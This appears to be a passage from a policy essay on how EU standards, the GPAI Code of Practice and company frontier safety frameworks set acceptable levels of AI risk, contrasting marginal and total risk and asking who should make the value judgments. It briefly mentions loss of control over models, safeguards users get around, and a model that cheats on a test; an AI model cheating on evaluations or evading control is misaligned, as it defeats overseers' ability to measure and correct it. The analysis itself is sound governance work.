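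Providers must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they decide whether a system is fit to sell. A note in the draft equates this with what people currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Good practice could then set the acceptable level of risk by default, much as the available control equipment did under OSHA's benzene standard. If established systems miss two emergencies in every 1,000 calls, a provider whose system also misses two can argue that the risk is acceptable, although nobody decided that two was tolerable. In a new field where every system misses 20, a provider can make the same argument for missing 20.

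There are good reasons to leave the number out. No single figure could suit systems as different as those that sort emergency calls, grade exams and steer surgical robots, and a committee of technical experts has no mandate to decide how many missed emergencies a country should accept. A provider knows what its product does and who depends on it. The state of the art also tends to improve, so the old criterion of a provider that falls behind may no longer look reasonable.

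The draft has separate sections on criteria for residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) and for overall residual risk. This at least makes how to combine risks a decision for the provider, whereas company frameworks often have no method for combining them.

### Comments that may wait for the next version

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry, dates the start of the formal enquiry on the draft to 7 May 2026 and the expected publication to 30 March 2027. National bodies collected comments at different times. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards association, took them until 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November for Germany's consultation on an edition in German and English. In early November, the project page for DIN's *AI Risk Management* still listed only drafts.

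Companies may start using the method before people who object to it get an answer. Standards bodies normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry. To speed up work on AI, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that they could skip this vote if the enquiry went well. They would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. If they do this with prEN 18228 and a critic shows that a clause contains a hidden value judgment, they may not correct it until the second edition.

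After publication, the European Commission must still cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal before it has full legal effect. Products that follow it are then presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The Commission has already cited a related standard on quality management, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, about a year after CEN and CENELEC said that the standard's enquiry would soon begin. If prEN 18228 is also cited, a provider that sets its own level by the prescribed process will be legally presumed to comply, and a regulator who thinks the level too lenient will have to rebut that presumption.

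### Tiers that each developer defines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with catastrophes more directly. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it is.

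The code calls for the probability and severity of harm, but developers may express them as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers or in words. Suppose three developers each believe that their model brings the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand or more people to 1.6 in 10,000. One reports a "moderate" risk, another reports "unlikely" with "high" impact, and the third reports the probability. The code permits all three formats, but an official with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could apply that limit only to the third report.

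Developers define tiers for each risk to judge whether it is acceptable. Each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though developers may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. Developers may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and it is not one of the four that the code specifies. They must also justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable.

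The code makes capability the main unit of measurement but leaves each developer to decide how much capability is too much. METR (2025) has published a template that developers can adapt for a framework under the code, with a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers. In an older version, METR suggests defining an "unacceptable" tier for cyberattacks as the ability to carry out attacks of a given sophistication autonomously. METR notes that developers can customise this wording, which the code does not prescribe. Two developers could therefore follow the code and set very different tiers.

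Developers must also leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that users find a way around. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, takes this to mean that developers should quantify the margin, but the code does not give a figure. Two developers with the same tiers and test results could therefore reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks, and testers find that it completes 30%. If one developer assumes that the true figure could be one and a half times as high, the model might reach 45% and stay below the tier, but if the other assumes that it could be twice as high, the model might reach 60% and cross it.

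The code gives more detail about who in a company should manage risk than about how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. If run well, this system can catch a manager who ignores the company's risk tiers, but it protects less against tiers that the whole company has set too high.

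Outside supervision is growing. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could presumably use these powers against a developer whose tiers it found indefensible, though it has published no tiers of its own.

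The AI Office has begun to restrict one choice of method, the "marginal-risk" clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, provided that it announces the change, finds that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the other developer. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists such clauses among the topics of the AI Office's meeting on 17 July 2026 with the companies that signed the code. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. A regulator can therefore influence which risks are accepted without setting a numerical threshold,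 by restricting the methods developers may use.

### Getting into a company's framework

A company framework first settles whether a risk gets assessed at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets five conditions for this: the harm has a plausible route, the ability that would cause it can be measured, the harm would reach the scale OpenAI calls severe, it is "net new", and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a similar list but doesn't require the risk to be measurable.

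Each condition has a sensible purpose, but a risk has to meet all of them. If each of the five conditions on OpenAI's list excluded one in five candidate risks, independently of the others, only about a third of the candidates would meet all five.

"Net new" means that people could not already bring about the outcome with existing tools and without the most advanced AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. An outcome is also net new if AI allows it on a larger scale, at a lower cost or by a less capable attacker, so old dangers that AI makes more common can still qualify. A fixed date such as 2021 also prevents a company from arguing that a danger is old because last year's model already created it.

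The other conditions exclude more. The table applies them to three invented risks.

| Risk | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Condition not met | Tracked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that a model helped to design | 1 in 100,000 | None | Yes |
| Dosing errors that hospitals could correct once they noticed them | 1 in 1,000 | Immediate or irremediable | No |
| A dangerous tendency that no existing test can detect | 1 in 1,000 | Measurable | No |

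The company tracks only the pathogen, the least likely of the three. A stricter limit would not make it act on the other two, although each is 100 times as likely. The same is true of harms that a severity scale leaves out.

OpenAI can fairly reply that a framework that controls model releases needs something to test. If no test can detect a tendency, no result could ever trigger a safeguard, and a company that tried to act on every such worry would have no consistent way to decide where to stop. OpenAI also keeps a list of research categories for dangers it studies that do not yet meet its conditions. A medical regulator might handle the dosing errors better. These answers are reasonable as long as nobody takes "all tracked risks are acceptable" to mean that all the model's risks are acceptable.

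In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked at how common such gaps are by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find risks that nobody has yet identified. The frameworks tended instead to concentrate on risk categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

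One limit of the scores is that all the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped to develop the standard they used. Another is that they judged companies' written commitments rather than their practices, and a company may search hard for unknown risks without promising to. But outsiders who want to predict a company's decisions or enforce its promises can rely only on its written commitments.

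### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

Most companies use capability thresholds to manage the risks in their frameworks. A threshold triggers safeguards only when a model reaches it, so the company accepts whatever risk a model just below the threshold poses, whether or not it has estimated that risk.

Suppose that 50 people a year try to carry out an attack that would kill a thousand people or more, and that without AI each has a 1 in 500,000 chance of succeeding. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a company sets its threshold at a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. The company would release a model just below the threshold without special safeguards, and that model could add nearly another 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance. If 500 people tried each year, a model just below the same threshold could add nearly 1 in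 1,000, ten times as much risk.

Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient requires a second judgment about how much risk to tolerate. Suppose there are 50 attackers again, but the model makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, so the model would add 9 in 10,000. If safeguards keep 90% of the attackers from getting any help, the model adds 0.9 in 10,000. If they keep 99% from getting help, it adds 0.09 in 10,000. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and either result might qualify, although the first is ten times the second.

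Stelling and colleagues argue that companies that do not state a risk tolerance still set one through their choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that took the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes tolerances, but 75% on governance.

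Companies have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds. They can test whether a model helps novices, but they can't count the people who would misuse it, and an estimate such as 1 in 500,000 would be little better than a guess. Adding a probability to the framework might only make it look more precise. A company could still publish its guess alongside the threshold. If it wrote "we assume about 50 attackers a year", readers would know roughly what the company will tolerate and could dispute the figure.

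### One limit and two verdicts

Now suppose an official does state a level. The yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people must not exceed 1 in 10,000. Assessors agree that the chance is 1.0 in 10,000 without a new model and 1.6 in 10,000 with it.

| Method | Figure the assessors compare with the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | 0.6 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Total risk | 1.6 in 10,000 | Fail |

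The assessors agree on the probabilities, the severity and the limit. They disagree only about whether the limit applies to the risk the model adds or to the total risk people face once the model is available. Announcing a limit of "no more than 1 in 10,000" therefore doesn't settle whether the model is acceptable, because that limit would permit it under one method and forbid it under the other.

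The documents don't make clear which of the two to use. The draft standard covers risks "associated with" an AI system, and the code covers systemic risks that stem from a model. Both phrases suggest the risk that the product itself creates, but neither specifies what to compare it with. Company frameworks tend towards marginal risk. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company stops development when a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario and no safeguard can prevent it. A model that only matched one already available might not meet the "uniquely" condition. Stelling and colleagues find that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, the baseline under which an equally capable model passes because it counts as adding no risk.

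### Can a regulator correct for the method?

People who defend the separation of method and level can answer this example by saying that officials can adjust the limit to suit the method. An official who knows that the assessors use total risk, and who wants to allow each model to add up to 1 in 10,000, can set the limit at 2 in 10,000, and the model then passes. In general, the equivalent limit on total risk is the baseline plus the permitted addition. Under the marginal method, an official who wants the total to stay at 1 in 10,000 can set the limit on added risk at zero, because the baseline already uses up the whole allowance.

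This answer is correct for one model, one kind of attack and a known baseline. It also describes how careful regulators already work. When HSE set its figure, it specified the size of the accident, the kind of site and the people exposed. A regulator for AI could do the same. Much of the trouble in the example would disappear if the official added "in total" or "above the risk without the model".

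The correction works only if the regulator controls the number. In Europe, the provider sets the criteria under the draft standard and the developer defines the tiers under the code, so officials have no number of their own to adjust. They can object to a company's choice, but only case by case, and often after the company has built the model.

A regulator that sets a numerical limit can still lose control of what the limit means if another body chooses the method. Suppose a parliament writes a limit of 1 in 10,000 into law, meaning total risk, and a standards committee later adopts the marginal method. The model with a total of 1.6 now passes. To restore the original meaning, the parliament would have to amend the law and lower the limit to zero. If the baseline then fell to 0.5 in 10,000, a limit of zero would be stricter than the parliament intended, and it would have to amend the law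 again to allow an addition of 0.5. A committee can revise a standard, and a company can revise its framework, faster than most parliaments can revise a law.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments in their frameworks without a clear justification, and that the lack of change logs made it hard to tell a reasonable update from a retreat. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that openly switched from assessing total risk to assessing marginal risk might not violate anything.

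A regulator also can't correct for a method it doesn't know. Suppose two developers each report a risk of 0.6 in 10,000. One means the total risk with its model in use, while the other means the risk its model adds to a baseline of 1.0 in 10,000, for a total of 1.6. A regulator who wants to keep the total below 1 in 10,000 should accept the first model and reject the second, but can't do so by setting a limit on the reported number, because it is the same for both.

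Martino Lena argues that this kind of blindness is common. In her view, assessing safety involves deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and the law does not require providers to disclose these as decisions. The AI Office's right to demand documents helps only if a company has written the decision down. In the example, the regulator would need to ask only one question, about the baseline, but would have to know to ask it.

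Standards bodies publish their methods, but they sometimes charge for them and don't always explain who argued for what. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German and English draft of prEN 18228, which is trivial for a company but may deter a citizen who wants to comment. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address the lack of openness in how organisations develop these standards.

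Sometimes a regulator knows the method and controls the number but still can't reach the decision it wants. Suppose a model affects two kinds of attack, each of which could kill a thousand people. The figures are yearly chances out of 10,000.

| Kind of attack | Without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Cyber | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

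A regulator concerned with how much risk the model adds might want to accept the biological risk and reject the cyber risk. A limit of 1.0 on added risk does this, but no single limit on total risk can, because any limit high enough to accept the biological total of 1.6 also accepts the cyber total of 1.4. The regulator could set separate limits on total risk, 2.0 for biological attacks and 1.2 for cyberattacks, but each is the baseline plus 1.0. The regulator would have to estimate both baselines again whenever the world changed, and would in effect be using the marginal method. This resembles the coal mine case, where the limit per ton had to become a limit per worker.

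The EU code's flexible formats create the same difficulty across companies. If one developer reports total risk, another reports the risk it adds and a third calls its risk "moderate", the regulator cannot hold them all to the same numerical limit. It could negotiate a separate limit with each company, but competitors would then see different figures and suspect favouritism. Requiring one format would be simpler.

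Capability thresholds can also be too coarse to enforce the risk limit a regulator wants. In the earlier example, 500 people a year were trying to carry out an attack, and a threshold set at doubling a novice's chance of success allowed a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. Lowering that risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a threshold at a 10% increase in the novice's chance. A trial like the one with 153 novices would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect an increase that small. The code requires tiers to be measurable, and no laboratory could run a trial of that size for every model, so a regulator who wanted a limit that strict would need another way to estimate the risk.

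## Who should make the value judgments that a method contains?

Companies and standards committees now choose most of the method for assessing AI risk. Some critics would remove the value judgments from the assessment and leave them only to officials. Others would have a public authority settle them before assessors begin. Still others accept that assessors will make them, but would open the process to the people affected.

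### Keeping science and policy apart

Anyone who has to decide about a risk needs to know how much caution the figures already contain. Suppose a pollutant probably kills 10 people a year, but the assessors report 50 to be careful. A proposal to remove it would cost $300 million a year, and the government values each life saved at $10 million. The official in charge also wants to be careful, so she will spend up to twice the value of the lives saved. With the likely figure, she would spend at most $200 million and reject the proposal. With the reported figure, she would spend up to $1 billion, so she approves it, applying a safety factor of ten when she meant to apply a factor of two.

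Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, makes this kind of complaint about US federal agencies. Since 1981, most of them have had to analyse the effects of their largest regulations, and the estimated benefits of health rules depend on risk assessments. Belzer wants agencies to restore the distinction between assessing and managing risk, which the Red Book committee also wanted. If officials can't tell where the science ends, they can't make sure their decisions match their intentions.

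The official in the example could correct for a known factor of five by dividing by five. But if the assessors had raised one pollutant's figure by a factor of five and another's by a factor of 50, she would need to know both factors. She could learn them only if the assessors had kept their caution separate from their estimates.

By Belzer's own account, attempts to separate risk assessment from risk management have a poor record. The White House budget office has told agencies since 1990 that their analyses must be objective, yet he finds that the line between the two has become increasingly blurred. Belzer thinks assessments contain policy choices that science "can inform but not determine" at least as often as officials interfere with the science, as critics sometimes accuse them of doing. He treats this as a lapse that agencies should correct. The same record also fits the view, suggested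 by the Red Book's inference options, that nobody can remove all these choices.

Vareman and Persson (2010), in *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?*, identify two aims for this separation. Society wants risk management to serve its goals, and scientists want to keep political views from influencing the assessment of facts. Vareman and Persson compare a model example of good science with a risk assessment and conclude that both involve values from outside science. Separation therefore can't make an assessment value-free. It can make matters worse for the public, who may have no access to the stage at which assessors make value judgments.

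Separating risk assessment from policy decisions can still stop a minister from ordering a convenient result. That protection is useful, but it covers the assessors' value judgments as well as their factual findings.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo denies that such findings show that values contaminate the evidence itself. In *Objectivity #3*, she argues that even when a policy rests on a statistical report, the standards for judging the policy need not be the right ones for judging the report. A responsible report shows how each choice of method raised or lowered the chance of finding a particular risk. For example, a test with 20 attempts is more likely to miss a rare ability than one with 200. How sensitive a test should be is a value judgment, but people who disagree about it can still check the test's chance of missing an ability with a 2% success rate, because that figure doesn't depend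 on their values.

Critics who think that nobody can separate facts from values have no such use for the figure. Mayo's position is more helpful to a regulator, and it is close to MacGillivray's advice to vary the assumptions and report what changes. It works less well for choices that have nothing to do with error, such as whether to count mine deaths per ton or per miner.

### Deciding before the assessors begin

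The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, calls written choices of this kind a risk assessment policy. Its definition, quoted in *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science* (Hartley and Pearce, 2014), begins "documented guidelines on the choice of options and associated judgments". In 2007 Codex members adopted principles that commit governments to consulting a broad range of people and then setting this policy before an assessment starts. The risk manager, meaning the authority that will later make the decision, is responsible for setting the policy, whereas agencies were to write the Red Book's default options as guidance on science.

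Such a policy has to specify which impacts the assessment covers, what counts as evidence and how much is enough. It also specifies how assessors should interpret the evidence, how they should handle uncertainty and how much precaution they should apply. For a crop that tolerates a weedkiller, for example, the ministry would decide whether to count the effects of farmers spraying more weedkiller. If the ministry excludes those effects, assessors can't find the crop unsafe because of them. Hartley and Pearce cite work by Millstone and colleagues, who think differences in these policies explain trade conflicts over hormones in beef, a hormone that makes cows give more milk, and genetically modified maize.

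Settling the policy early makes it harder to pick a method for the verdict it gives. A ministry that chooses between added risk and total risk before any company has applied doesn't yet know who will gain. Officials also remain answerable for the choice, and the assessors can proceed with their work. In the previous section, two developers each reported a risk of 0.6 in 10,000 but used different baselines. If an authority had fixed the baseline beforehand, it would have received comparable figures.

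The European Union accepted the Codex principles, but according to Hartley and Pearce it didn't recognise which of its documents they applied to. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose job is to assess risks, issued "Guidance" that told companies and assessors what to consider, and presented it as the scientific opinion of independent experts. EFSA often consulted the public on drafts, but it accepted only scientific comments. In a 2012 consultation on genetically modified animals, it said it would not consider submissions about policy, which was outside its remit.

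EFSA had a fair reason, since it has no authority to make policy. Under the Codex rules, that was the European Commission's job. But the Commission also treated the guidance as science, so people who objected to a value judgment in it had nobody to complain to. Hartley and Pearce conclude that scientists who are not democratically accountable were making policy under a "cloak" of objectivity.

An authority for AI could make the same mistake by calling the choice of a baseline or a severity scale technical. An authority that recognised these as policy choices would still miss others. For example, a policy written in 2024 might well have omitted how to score a model that cheats on a test. Evaluators would have to decide for themselves, and the authority would need a way to learn what they decided and amend the policy before the next assessment.

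### Managing values in the open

Elliott (2019), in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, doubts that scientists can or should avoid value judgments, and proposes that they manage them well. He counts choices with social or ethical consequences as value judgments, even when the scientist never considered those consequences. One of his examples is the definition of an endocrine disruptor, a substance that disturbs the body's hormones. In the mid-1990s the EPA's research programme included any outside agent that interferes with natural hormones, while the EU and the World Health Organization included only those that harm health as a result.

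Suppose ten chemicals alter hormones, and scientists have shown that three of them cause harm. A law that bans endocrine disruptors would ban all ten if the definition requires only that a chemical alter hormones, but only three if it also requires evidence of harm. An official who thinks three is too few can't fix this with a stricter limit, because the law already bans every chemical that meets the definition.

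Elliott offers three rules of thumb. Scientists should be transparent about their data, methods and assumptions, so that others can see where values influenced the work. Their choices should reflect widely shared ethical principles or, where people disagree about those, broad social priorities. They should also engage with the people affected, so that these people can discuss their priorities and challenge the choices.

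Elliott acknowledges that each has limits. Nobody can disclose every judgment, and disclosure doesn't always show what another choice would have produced. Critics who reanalyse a study's data can't recover data that the researchers never collected. As an example of a social priority, he notes that American and European procedures tend to overestimate the risks of industrial chemicals because the public cares so much about protecting health. Belzer objects to this hidden caution, and Elliott accepts that it has economic costs on which reasonable people disagree. How well engagement works depends on who takes part and whether they have the resources to defend their views.

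The US National Research Council's report *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposed a process in which analysis alternates with deliberation, and the people affected help frame the problem as well as comment on the results. For example, a miners' union that helped statisticians plan a study of coal mine safety could ask for deaths per miner as well as deaths per ton before any data was collected. The analysts would then report both rates. This process takes longer than commissioning a report, and the group can't discuss every technical detail.

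Much of regulatory science follows standard guidelines, many of them from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Elliott points out that such guidelines only move the dispute to the committee that writes them. Civil society organisations sometimes struggle to join these committees, which gives an advantage to participants with money and political influence.

### How much safety is reasonable?

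The EU's AI Act raises the same problem, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the drafts in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. The Commission's original text required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". A provider can always add one more safeguard, so it still has to decide where to stop, even though this wording seems to avoid any weighing of safety against cost.

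Makers of medical devices had already worked under such a rule. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of the medical-device standard, ISO 14971, that let makers consider costs. Afterwards, the organisations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a maker could stop reducing risk. Makers still weighed costs against risk, but some consultants advised them to put the analysis in a separate document, where an inspector was less likely to see it.

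Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases. The result depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They also recommend a stricter, related test, "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a provider only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a safeguard would cost €4 million and prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If the regulator values a life at €5 million, the benefit is €1 million.

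| Rule | Most the provider must spend | Safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up to the benefit | €1 million | No |
| Cost up to three times the benefit | €3 million | No |
| Cost up to ten times the benefit | €10 million | Yes |
| As far as possible | No limit | Yes |

Whoever picks the multiple makes a value judgment, but at least people can see and dispute it. One objection is that companies would do the weighing, and they gain by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that regulators should require companies to resolve doubts in favour of precaution, and that the people who set the terms need political legitimacy. They doubt that standards bodies have this legitimacy, because most members are industry insiders with little experience of human rights. They want affected groups to take part and a public body, such as the AI Office, to write guidance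 on what is acceptable.

Their article predates the final Act, which did not settle the matter. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann finds that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy. Under the Act, developers make some of these choices, and standards bodies and regulators are meant to work out acceptable levels over time.

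Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* that standards bodies should make fewer value judgments. Applying ideas such as fairness means answering "hard normative questions", and they propose that standards require tests, documentation and public reports so that others can answer them. They want those decisions made by local people who have the legitimacy to make them.

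A standard for software that sorts emergency calls could let each emergency service choose its own setting. Suppose the provider has to publish that one setting misses one emergency in 1,000 and raises 200 false alarms, while another misses five and raises 40. A city with many ambulances might choose the first setting. A rural service with two ambulances might choose the second, because a crew sent to a false alarm can't reach a real emergency.

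Disclosing a method's value judgments to a local body suits risks that fall mostly on the people who make the choice. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond the town or country that accepted the risk, so no local body could legitimately accept it for everyone else. For catastrophes, the disclosure would have to go to an authority that answers to a much larger public.

### Who drafts the European AI standards

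Joint Technical Committee 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC attended, along with groups representing consumers (ANEC) and small businesses (SBS) and several non-profit organisations.

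Outsiders can't easily find out who the others work for. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on participants' affiliations. The committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that only 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, and cautions that the respondents may not be representative. If those groups supplied 74 of the replies, a bare majority, and none of the 49 people who didn't reply belonged to them, they would make up 38% of those eligible.

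Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, counted differently. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a second-hand account, gives the group's figures as 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The two counts use different categories, so both could be accurate. For example, a consultant with technology companies as clients might call himself independent, while the campaigners might count him as corporate. The group has asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

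Unions and consumer groups do influence the drafts. SBS leads the working group that is writing the risk management standard, and ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness. In CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC describes its contributions to the risk management and quality management standards. ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI.

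Civil society groups can't vote on the standards. The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC* describes a committee made up mostly of industry representatives, in which civil society has far fewer resources and less technical knowledge. The national standards bodies hold the votes, and access to them can be just as poor. Of 14 member states that answered a survey in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, unions, consumers or academics take part. Most of the experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described the barriers to civil society as prohibitive, citing the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

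ANEC also objects to the committee's task. It demands that "Standards must not decide fundamental rights" and wants legislators to set the essential requirements before technical work begins. This is close to the Codex idea of setting policy first.

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. These are good reasons to include companies when the committee decides how to measure a system's error rate, but weaker reasons to let them help decide how many errors people should tolerate.

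### Delay and secrecy

Bringing more people into the process takes time. The AI standards were due in August 2025, but by that April the standards bodies expected the work to extend into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). According to slides published by the Council of the EU, consensus takes time and many of the experts who joined were new to drafting. Delay also affects the method, because companies use their own rules until a standard exists.

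In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would make final comments on each draft, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus. ANEC accepts that timing matters but insists that speed must not weaken inclusiveness (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

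A public enquiry can still stop a draft. The draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough votes in January 2026, so its drafters had to revise it. But people comment on a finished text, after the drafters have chosen what to measure and what to leave out.

The records that would show how they chose are closed. The Commission argues that agendas, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards that have legal effect. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court has not ruled on the documents behind those standards. A union can therefore read a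 severity scale, but not the discussion that would help explain why it ignores some harm to workers.

Moving the decision elsewhere would not end the lobbying. If the AI Office wrote a risk assessment policy, companies would send their experts there. The advantage is that the office belongs to a public institution that answers to the European Parliament, while CEN and CENELEC are private bodies.

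### What a public panel could decide

Organised groups can't speak for everyone a catastrophe might affect, so another option is a panel of ordinary people. An authority would select perhaps 100 people by lot, have experts with different views brief them, and give them several days to reach recommendations. *From technology to democracy*, a study of participation under the AI Act, finds that standards, voluntary codes and test schemes are not democratic in themselves, and that much depends on the spaces for deliberation around them, which could include a panel. In his slides for *Managing Values in Science and Risk Assessment*, Elliott lists a more adversarial version, the "science court", as another form of engagement.

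A panel can't discuss choices it doesn't know about, and Elliott observes that scientists themselves often don't recognise that they are making value judgments. People asked how much risk of catastrophe they would accept are unlikely to ask whether the figure applies to each model or to the whole industry. There are also too many choices to discuss, since ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 versions of a method.

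Specialists could reduce the number of decisions by trying these versions on invented AI systems. If only three of the ten decisions changed a verdict, the panel could concentrate on those. The specialists would also have to turn the decisions into questions that other people can answer. Few people have a view on the slope of an FN line, but most could say whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The specialists would still influence the result, because they choose the test cases and word the questions. It would help if a union or consumer group's own experts checked both, which is a reason to pay for such experts. ANEC now has a task force of nine consumer experts on AI, but a foundation fund pays for it, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*.

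Separate panels could also make assessments impossible to compare. If each of the EU's 27 countries chose its own severity scale and baseline, a developer might have to produce 27 assessments of one model. A single European panel would avoid this but would be more remote from the people it represents. In either case the panel could only advise, since voters would not elect its members and could not remove them. The AI Office would have to adopt the panel's recommendations, or explain why it had not, before developers submitted their results.
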